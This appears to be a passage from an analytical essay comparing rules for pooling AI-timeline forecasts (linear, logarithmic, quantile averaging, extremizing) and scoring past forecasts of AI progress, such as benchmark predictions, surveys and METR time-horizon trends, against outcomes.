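The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding. For a yes-or-no event it takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

The odds in the example are 0.887, 0.124 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.548, which converts back to a probability of 0.548/1.548, or 35 per cent. Samotsvety's forecast is itself a geometric mean of odds, which Epoch AI calculated after fitting a curve to each of the eight team members' forecasts.

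The logarithmic pool's score is never worse than its members' average score, and the margin is the same whatever the actual arrival date.

| Logarithmic penalty | Advanced AI by 2050 | No advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average | 1.16 | 0.56 |
| Linear pool | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.04 | 0.44 |

The logarithmic pool improves on the average by 0.12 in both columns. The linear pool gains more if advanced AI arrives by 2050 and less if it doesn't.

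The two rules differ most when a member's probability is close to zero. The table shows how the pools would change if semi-informative priors had given a probability below 11 per cent.

| Semi-informative priors, by 2050 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 39% | 35% |
| 1% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 10% |
| 0 | 36% | 0 |

If one member gives an event a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero, unless another member is certain that the event will happen, in which case the pool is undefined. Forecasters can avoid both problems by setting a minimum probability. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) replaced 0 with 0.1 per cent and 100 per cent with 99.9 per cent when combining forecasts of world events. The choice of minimum can have a large effect on the result, as the table shows.

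Sensitivity to extreme forecasts is useful if the extreme forecaster knows something the others don't. In one example from the comments on the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 20 million. In another example from the comments, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine assume the sequence is rare, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. Here the outlier is right, even though the estimates could be the same as in the lottery example.

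The post argues for the linear pool, partly because the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't sum to 100 per cent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each assign 50 per cent to a different outcome and 25 per cent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds then gives each outcome a probability of 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.5 per cent.

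The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. But the answer then depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. With two outcomes, "by 2050" and "after 2050 or never", combining the three AI forecasts gives a 35.4 per cent chance of arrival by 2050. Splitting the first outcome into "by 2030" and "2030 to 2050" lowers that chance to 33.9 per cent. The linear pool gives 39.3 per cent either way.

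Some commenters replied that the best rule is an empirical question, and that averaging log odds had worked better on forecasting platforms. One also simulated experts who watch the same developing situation but stop watching at different times. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities, because the experts who stop later know more and so tend to make more extreme forecasts. The simulation resembles a group of forecasters who follow the same AI news with different amounts of attention, not two models with incompatible assumptions.

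### Averaging the dates

Forecasters can also average the dates at which the members reach the same probability. These dates are quantiles of the distributions, so this is called quantile averaging:

pooled date for probability p = w₁ × (member 1's date for p) + … + wₙ × (member n's date for p)

In the example, the dates for a 10 per cent chance are 2031, 2044 and 2024, and their average is 2033. The medians can't be averaged exactly, because the median for semi-informative priors is known only to be after 2100. The average median is therefore after 2065, but it could be much later. If the missing median were 2500, the average would be 2198. A member that gives the event less than a 50 per cent chance of ever happening has no median to average.

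Drawing straight lines between the published figures gives a rough estimate of the probability by 2050. The members reach 18 per cent in about 2035, 2089 and 2027, which average to 2050. Quantile averaging therefore gives about 18 per cent by 2050, less than half the linear pool's figure, because the 2089 date makes the average much later than the other two dates.

Quantile averaging does not have the logarithmic pool's problem with a member that gives zero probability to early dates, because that member just contributes later dates to the average. But Taylor and Meng (2023) point out in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that quantile averaging fails when a member's cumulative probability stays flat over a range of dates. Suppose a model gives AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 with current methods, and otherwise no chance before 2060. Its 30 per cent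 quantile could then be any date from 2030 to 2060.

The next example compares how wide the pools are when two bell-shaped forecasts get equal weights. Forecast A has a mean of 2035 and a standard deviation of 3 years, and Forecast B has a mean of 2055 and a standard deviation of 9 years.

| Rule | Mean date | Standard deviation | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2045 | 12.0 years | Two peaks, near 2035 and 2055 |
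| Quantile averaging | 2045 | 6.0 years | One peak, at 2045 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2037 | 4.0 years | One peak, at 2037 |

With the same weights, quantile averaging and the linear pool have the same mean date, but quantile averaging gives a narrower distribution. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* extends this result to other measures of spread, under a condition that rarely fails in practice. The logarithmic pool puts its peak much closer to A because A is more confident. For bell-shaped forecasts, each member's influence on the pooled mean is inversely proportional to its variance, so A counts nine times as much as B despite the equal weights. This helps if A has better evidence but hurts if A is merely overconfident.

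The best rule has varied across past comparisons. Taylor and Meng review studies in which quantile averaging did better than probability averaging for economic surveys, the two were about equal for wave heights, and the results for electricity prices were mixed. Across many studies of expert judgement, which are closest to AI timelines, probability averaging was noticeably more accurate. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that uses past outcomes to decide how much of each method to use, but timeline forecasters have no such outcomes.

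### Extremizing

All the rules so far give a result between the lowest and highest forecast. Satopää argues in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that this wastes information. He imagines two doctors who examine the same patient. One looks only at a scan and the other only at a blood test, and each gives a 90 per cent chance that the patient is healthy. Every kind of average gives 90 per cent, but someone who saw both results should be more confident.

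Extremizing means moving the pooled probability further in the direction in which the evidence points. One common formula is

extremized odds = b × (pooled odds ÷ b)^a

Here b is the base rate, the odds before anyone looks at the evidence, and a is a number above 1 that sets how far probabilities move away from the base rate. Many forecasters use a base rate of 50 per cent, so b is 1, and probabilities below 50 per cent move towards zero while those above it move towards 100 per cent.

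The right base rate is often not 50 per cent. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10 per cent of days. A forecast of 40 per cent is more extreme there than one of 30 per cent, although it is closer to 50. In the example of the doctors, if half of such patients are healthy and the two tests are independent, the combined chance that the patient is healthy is 99 per cent. If 90 per cent of such patients are healthy, the chance remains 90 per cent, because neither test has changed it.

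For AI timelines, the base rate can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the probability. The logarithmic pool in the example gives 35 per cent by 2050. Extremizing with a = 1.5 lowers this to 29 per cent from a base rate of 50 per cent, but raises it to 54 per cent from the 11 per cent given by semi-informative priors, which Davidson designed as a starting point. The 54 per cent is exactly the logarithmic pool of biological anchors and Samotsvety alone, because extremizing in this case removes semi-informative priors from the average and keeps it only as the base rate.

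| Rule, with equal weights | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | about 18% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 50% | 29% |
| Logarithmic pool | 35% |
| Linear pool | 39% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized from 11% | 54% |

How far to extremize depends on how much information the members share. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined answer is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, it is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so one can't tell which combined answer is right without knowing what each of them saw.

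Another method estimates from the forecasts themselves how much information the forecasters share, and extremizes accordingly. In a test on 123 events predicted by 44 "superforecasters", the top performers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, this method had a Brier score of 0.123 (lower is better), compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the plain average. Only 23 of the events happened, so moving low probabilities closer to zero was likely to help.

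Even so, they report that a superforecaster team's average forecast often needs little or no extremizing, because each member already knows most of what the others know. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that with enough shared information, the best combined forecast can even be closer to the base rate than the average is.

AI forecasters share much of their information. If biological anchors and Samotsvety had updated from the same 11 per cent base rate on separate evidence, the combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 would be 91 per cent. But Samotsvety's forecast already relies partly on models like biological anchors, so this calculation would count much of the evidence twice. Satopää himself notes that a plain average can work well when forecasters rely on very similar information. There is little reason to extremize forecasts of transformative AI, because there are no past outcomes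 from which to estimate a and no agreed base rate. Extremizing is easier to justify for short-term questions on which forecasters have separate sources and a long record.

### Epoch AI's two combined forecasts

Epoch AI combined ten forecasts in its review, using one rule for the outputs of five explicit models and another for five forecasts based on judgement. Eight members of staff weighted each model by how likely its assumptions were to be roughly right, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI then averaged the staff's weights.

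Among the models, biological anchors received 50 per cent of the weight and semi-informative priors 28 per cent. The other three were whole brain emulation and models based on the rate of important discoveries in AI and on past jumps in economic growth. Samotsvety had the largest weight in the judgement group, at 40 per cent, followed by Metaculus at 23 per cent. The rest went to Cotra's personal forecast, the researcher Holden Karnofsky's forecast, and the AI Impacts survey.

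| Group | Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgement | Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool because they are based on different assumptions. Each model's weight represents the probability that its assumptions are right. The judgement-based forecasts were meant to include everything the forecasters knew, so Epoch AI treated them as different people's information about the same question.

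The choice of rule made almost no difference for the judgement group. Applying Epoch AI's weights to the published probabilities for 2050 gives 57 per cent with either rule. The same calculation for the models gives 29 per cent with the linear pool and 24 per cent with the geometric mean of odds. Epoch AI's own figure is 27 per cent, probably because it used the fitted curves instead of the published probabilities.

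The choice of weights affected the probability of arrival by 2050 more than the choice of combination rule did. One member of staff gave biological anchors 14 per cent of the weight and another gave it 83 per cent. With a linear pool, the first person's weights give a 16 per cent chance by 2050 and the second person's give 41 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that the combined dates were even more sensitive to the rule than to the weights, which can be true of medians and later dates, where the models' long tails have a large influence.

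Epoch AI did not merge the two groups into one forecast, which would have given the models' evidence extra weight.

### Averaging models that contradict each other

One could object that an average of contradictory models does not correspond to any consistent set of assumptions. The linear pool's 39 per cent does not follow from the assumptions of biological anchors or semi-informative priors, or from Samotsvety's reasoning.

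The reply is that a linear pool describes uncertainty about which world we are in. If a patient has one of two diseases with equal probability, and 80 per cent of patients survive one and 20 per cent survive the other, the patient's chance of survival is 50 per cent. Neither disease has a 50 per cent survival rate, but that is the right probability until a test shows which disease it is. Epoch AI's reasoning for the models has the same form:

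P(AI by t) = P(model 1 is right) × P(AI by t if model 1 is right) + P(model 2 is right) × P(AI by t if model 2 is right) + …

The objection is stronger against quantile averaging. In the example with two bell-shaped forecasts, quantile averaging makes 2045 the most likely date, but forecast A gives less than a 0.1 per cent chance of arrival after 2045. If A and B are rival theories and one of them is right, the peak at 2045 is misleading. The linear pool's two peaks are more useful to a planner, who may need one plan for 2035 and another for 2055.

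When forecasters average related quantities separately, they can produce a scenario that no model predicts. Suppose one model predicts that AI will arrive in 2030 after a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, and another predicts 2046 and 10³² FLOP. Averaging the dates and the exponents gives a run of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2038, which neither model predicts. Forecasters can keep the scenarios consistent by repeatedly picking a model at random according to the weights and taking both the date and the compute from it.

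Epoch AI's formula also assumes that exactly one of the models is right, but all of them may be wrong. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight to "none of these" and assigning that option a broad distribution over arrival dates. If the option gets 20 per cent of the weight and its distribution puts a 50 per cent chance on arrival by 2050, the linear pool of the three forecasts rises from 39 to 41 per cent. Adding the option changes little when its probability is close to the existing average, but it matters a great deal for dates to which every model gives almost no probability.

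### The same calculation in late 2026

The forecasts in Epoch AI's review are now out of date. More recently, the AI Futures team put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Combining the two ends of that range gives 50 per cent with either the linear or the logarithmic pool, because both ends are equally far from 50 per cent.

Adding semi-informative priors makes a large difference. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as a trial and the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance of success in 2027 after 71 failed years is 1/(71 + 300), or 0.27 per cent. The event is defined slightly differently, but the comparison is close enough to show the effect.

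| Forecasts combined, with equal weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 35%, 65% and 0.27% | 33% | 12% |

The 12 per cent is hard to defend. In the logarithmic pool, the 0.27 per cent counts as very strong evidence against AI in 2027, but it comes from a model that uses no evidence about what AI systems can do. The 33 per cent is reasonable only for someone who thinks there is a one in three chance that evidence about what AI systems can do is irrelevant. The 50 per cent is weak for a different reason, which is that it comes from a single team.

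## How AI forecasts and their combinations have scored

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether the average of several forecasting models of AI progress scores better than the best single model. Researchers have scored combined forecasts from language models, but on questions about other subjects. For AI progress, they have scored individual methods and survey medians.

### Combinations of language models

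*ForecastGym* (2026) compares four language models' forecasts of world events with a prediction market's prices. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) from the last time the models forecast each question.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best of the four language models | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four | 0.219 |
| Median of the four | 0.215 |
| Half mean of the four, half market | 0.189 |
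| One-fifth mean of the four, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

The mean and the median of the language models' forecasts did about as well as the best model, so a forecaster who used either one lost almost nothing by not knowing beforehand which model would be best. But the market's forecast alone beat every combination of it with the models' forecasts.

We can work out why from the scores. The Brier score of an even mix is (0.219 + 0.176 + 2c)/4, where c is the mean product of the two forecasts' errors. The even mix scored 0.189, so c is about 0.18. This is larger than the market's own score of 0.176, so by Winter and Nychka's condition, no positive weight on the language models could have improved on the market. The error correlation was about 0.92, and adding the models would have helped only if it had been below 0.90. Using the same c to calculate the other mixture's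 score gives 0.179, which matches its actual score.

A single model won more clearly in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament about the prospects of new business ventures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best forecaster, beating an average of the top three language models, an average of all 20, and an average of all the humans and models together. Combining Gemini with the best human gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, also lower than Gemini's alone. Equal weights do poorly when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy, as they did here. However, identifying Gemini as the best required the tournament's outcomes.

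Aitchison and colleagues found the opposite on Metaculus questions, where the best split of a fixed number of forecasts always included more than one system.

### Six methods of predicting benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of methods for forecasting AI progress. The methods use an AI system's training compute or release date to predict its benchmark score, either directly with an S-shaped curve or by first predicting a general measure of ability and then converting that into a score.

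One measure was the system's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two systems' answers and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, a single number that summarizes a system's results on many benchmarks. Combining the two starting points with the three routes gives six methods.

For the backtest, the researchers sorted 38 AI systems into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then repeated this for each later group, using all the groups before it. They scored only the predictions for leading systems, on six benchmarks. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

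| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method was more than twice as accurate as the worst. Release date did better than compute on both indirect routes, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But it was the worst of four predictors in a separate test on all the systems, with a typical error of 14.6 points compared with 6.8 for PC-1. Release date is a poor guide to how capable an ordinary system is, since weak and strong systems come out in the same month, but a good guide to how capable the leading systems are.

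Pimpale and colleagues did not average their six methods, but the methods' errors show how hard it would have been for an average to beat the best one. If every pair of methods had the same error correlation, an equal-weight average of all six would have beaten the best method only if that correlation was below 0.34. The threshold rises to 0.51 without the worst method, and to 0.72 for an average of the best two. All six methods use the same benchmarks and systems, so their error correlations are probably above 0.34. An average of the best two had a better chance, although both start from the release date.

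The ranking is uncertain because there are few leading systems to test on and some test periods covered only two months, while the published forecasts extended almost a year ahead. The researchers made those forecasts with the second-place method, which goes from release date through Elo, rather than the winner. They chose it because nearly all leading systems had Elo ratings, but many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

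### The forecasts for early 2026

The published forecasts covered three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1.

For the first two, Pimpale and colleagues made a low forecast for AI systems with simple tools and a high one for systems with the best tools and prompts available. On SWE-bench Verified, these forecasts were 54 and 87 per cent, a gap of 33 points, which is far larger than the typical error of any method in the backtest.

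The next table uses the high forecasts, except for RE-Bench, which had only a low forecast. It also shows the median forecast from an AI Digest survey and the equal-weight average of the two. The outcomes are the best scores at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Even mix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
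| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 64% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1.13 |

The trend model and the survey both forecast too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two benchmarks. The outcome never fell between the two forecasts, so mixing them could not beat the better one on any of the three. The trend model was slightly better on two benchmarks, and the survey was much better on RE-Bench. In early 2025, there was no good way to know which forecast would be better on each benchmark, and mixing them would have avoided the largest miss.

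Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They fitted the curves mostly to systems whose gains came from larger training runs, just as developers were starting to train systems to reason at length before answering. Their only RE-Bench results came from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the best performance. Their central date for reaching the human expert's score was around December 2026, about a year too late. The 95 per cent interval contained the outcome, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

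*AI 2027* was the third forecast that was too high on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Predicting no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. Adding *AI 2027* to a combination would not have corrected the other two forecasts, because it was also too high.

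### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, mostly readers of its newsletter and people who saw it on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so they were far from a random sample of experts. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, include the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

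| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

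The median forecast was too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, so at least half of the forecasts for each erred in the same direction. On public concern, repeating the starting value would have been about eight times as accurate as the median.

It is not clear how many individuals the median beat. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of several staff members, the best of whom came tenth out of 413 forecasters, but it does not rank the median. On each question, the median is at least as accurate as half of the forecasters, because if it is too low, everyone below it is even further off. Few individuals are in the top half on every question, so the median probably ranked well overall, much as the COVID-19 ensemble did.

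The median's success on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median was about 30 per cent below the outcome among people who answered before o3 was announced, and about 10 per cent above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, and the overall median missed by less than a point. A careful forecaster in January 2025 would have dropped the older answers because they predated important news, and would have ended up with a worse forecast. That news was also somewhat misleading, since o3's reported score of 24 per cent came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, whose tests determined the final outcome, measured o3 at about 19 per cent at most.

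Revenue is a good example of a shared error in an input. The survey gave everyone a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. From the correct starting value, that growth would have given about $22 billion and reduced the miss from $14 billion to less than $9 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

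Cotra made the same mistake. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she probably multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth factor, which gave her about $17 billion. She came third in the survey overall, so even one of its best forecasters could not have corrected the median on this question.

Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65 per cent for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent, though three questions are far too few to judge by.

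Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, 70 to 87 per cent of the ranges contained the outcome, which is good calibration for a fast-moving field. On revenue, only 58 per cent did.

Single teams have records too, but these are harder to compare because whether a hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 (48 per cent) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

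### The 2022 tournament

A longer test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. They cover subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

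The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That would have been a good reason to combine their forecasts if their errors had been independent, but both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters gave only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that then happened. If this is an average over several results, their mean Brier score on them was at least 0.82, more than three times as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

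Averaging cannot fix this kind of error. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is either 0 or 1, so all forecasts between them err in the same direction. The average can beat the best forecaster only over many questions, when different people are closest on different ones. If AI keeps progressing faster than nearly everyone expects, the same optimistic forecasters will be closest every time, and averaging their forecasts with the others will give a less accurate result than using theirs alone.

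Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026 also shared an error. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and the AI Futures simulation had made a large speed-up very unlikely. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, so any average of the earlier forecasts would have been too low.

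### Biological anchors

Nobody can score the main forecast from biological anchors until transformative AI arrives, but Cotra's later forecasts suggest that she thinks its dates were too late. The 2020 model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, an average of less than one percentage point a year. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would outperform the world's best human expert in every field by the end of that year, and a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated.

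This is a change of opinion, not an outcome, and it does not show which input was wrong, because several errors can delay a forecast by about the same amount. The next table uses the earlier invented example, in which effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, assuming that transformative AI needs a trillion times today's effective compute.

| Assumptions | Years until transformative AI |
|---|---|
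| Original assumptions | 16 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient each year instead of twice | 13 |
| The compute requirement is a thousand times smaller | 12 |
| Both changes | 10 |

If transformative AI arrived after about 12 years, a forecaster could not tell from the date alone whether the growth rate or the compute requirement had been wrong. The forecast date could also be right because two errors cancelled, for example if algorithms improved faster than expected but spending grew more slowly.

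The growth inputs can be checked every year, so a retrospective should score them separately. Underestimating growth in spending, computation per dollar or algorithmic efficiency makes the forecast too late, and overestimating any of them makes it too early. In Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, release date predicted leading scores better than training compute did on the indirect routes, which is some indirect evidence that algorithms matter a great deal. They also point out that methods based on compute within one family of AI systems underestimate future scores because they miss algorithmic advances between families.

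The compute requirement is much harder to check. If AI systems have not become transformative at a given level of compute, the low anchors lose some support, but the high ones remain untested. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of the growth inputs would not reduce the largest uncertainty in the model.

### A test on the time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, gives a simple test of whether to average two trends. In March 2025, the leading horizon was about an hour. A forecaster could then have extended either the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, or a faster recent trend, in which it doubled every four. By November 2026, 20 months later, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

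| Forecast made in March 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours | 1.9 too low |
| Geometric mean of the two trends | 15 hours | 0.8 too low |
| Doubling every four months | 32 hours | 0.2 too high |

The outcome fell between the two trends' forecasts, so the average forecast had a smaller error than the mean of the two trends' errors, which was 1.1 doublings. The average was far more accurate than the slow trend but clearly less accurate than the fast one. It would have beaten both only if the outcome had been between about 10 and 22 hours. An ordinary average of the two forecasts in hours would have given 20 hours, closer to the outcome but still less accurate than the fast trend. The fast trend gives almost exactly 27 hours with the 50-minute time horizon that Kwa and colleagues first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

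#### Picking the fast trend in advance

*METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's original report mentioned that horizons might be doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points to support this. If six systems came out at even intervals over a year, and each one's horizon was typically half a doubling off the trend, the estimated pace would have a standard error of 0.05 doublings a month. The slow trend of 0.14 doublings a month and the fast one of 0.25 would then be only about two standard errors apart, so six points would be only weak evidence for the faster pace.

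There was also reason to expect faster progress, because developers had begun to train AI systems to reason before answering. Pimpale and colleagues raised this possibility in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has since found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time these systems appeared in 2024. In March 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have given the fast trend more than half the weight, but a combination would have needed to give it more than 77 per cent to beat the fast trend alone.

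The evidence was stronger by the end of that year. The table compares the same forecasts with two later systems, which METR measured before it revised its tasks.

| System | Seven-month trend | Geometric mean | Four-month trend | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 3.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |

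The fast trend was closest both times, so someone who picked models by their recent record would have chosen it in November 2025. They might then have done worse than the average. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on METR's revised tasks. Extending that by a year gives 17 hours on the slow trend and 42 on the fast one. The geometric mean of the two is 27 hours, which is the figure METR later reported.

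Cotra's forecast from January 2026 was also close. She gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours. She had considered both the older and the more recent pace, which is similar to averaging the two trends.

#### The change of tasks

The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of tasks, so the comparison is unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If the new tasks are harder for AI systems than old tasks of the same length, 27 hours on the new set could correspond to a longer horizon on the old one.

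A rise in the time horizon from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year means one doubling every 5.1 months, but METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, 5.3 hours would have become about 53, and a different forecast would have scored best.

| Forecast made in | Slow trend | Geometric mean | Fast trend | Closest if the outcome is 27 hours | Closest if the outcome is 53 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
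| March 2025 | 7 hours | 15 hours | 32 hours | Fast trend | Fast trend |
| November 2025 | 17 hours | 27 hours | 42 hours | Geometric mean | Fast trend |

If the comparable figure is 53 hours, even the fast trend was too low from both starting points, so no average of the two trends could have been closer than the fast one. The average's perfect result from November 2025 may therefore come from the change of tasks. The finding that the slow trend was never the closest is much more reliable, because it holds in all four cases.

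Earlier checks give some reassurance about growth rates but not about individual horizons. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for the three earliest systems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which is too little to turn a seven-month trend into a four-month one. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

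An error that changes the first and last measurements by the same factor leaves the number of doublings unchanged, but an error in only the last one does not. If 27 hours on the new tasks were equivalent to only 12 hours on the old ones, the average would have been the best of the March 2025 forecasts. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If METR had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than it appears.

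The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is less of a problem for this test, because the horizons here all start above 30 minutes. But the slow trend was fitted partly to systems with horizons within that stretch.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. That would put the 50 per cent horizon on these tasks at around two or three hours, well below all three of the March 2025 forecasts. Naam finds a larger gap at an 80 per cent success rate. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes for Google's, while estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

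The low level does not show that the slow trend had the right growth rate. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35 per cent of tasks twice as long by October. At a given success rate in this range, the length of task they could do therefore more than doubled in seven months. A fair test of the two trends on real work would also need the horizon on the same kind of task in March 2025, but OpenAI's published comparison starts in March 2026.
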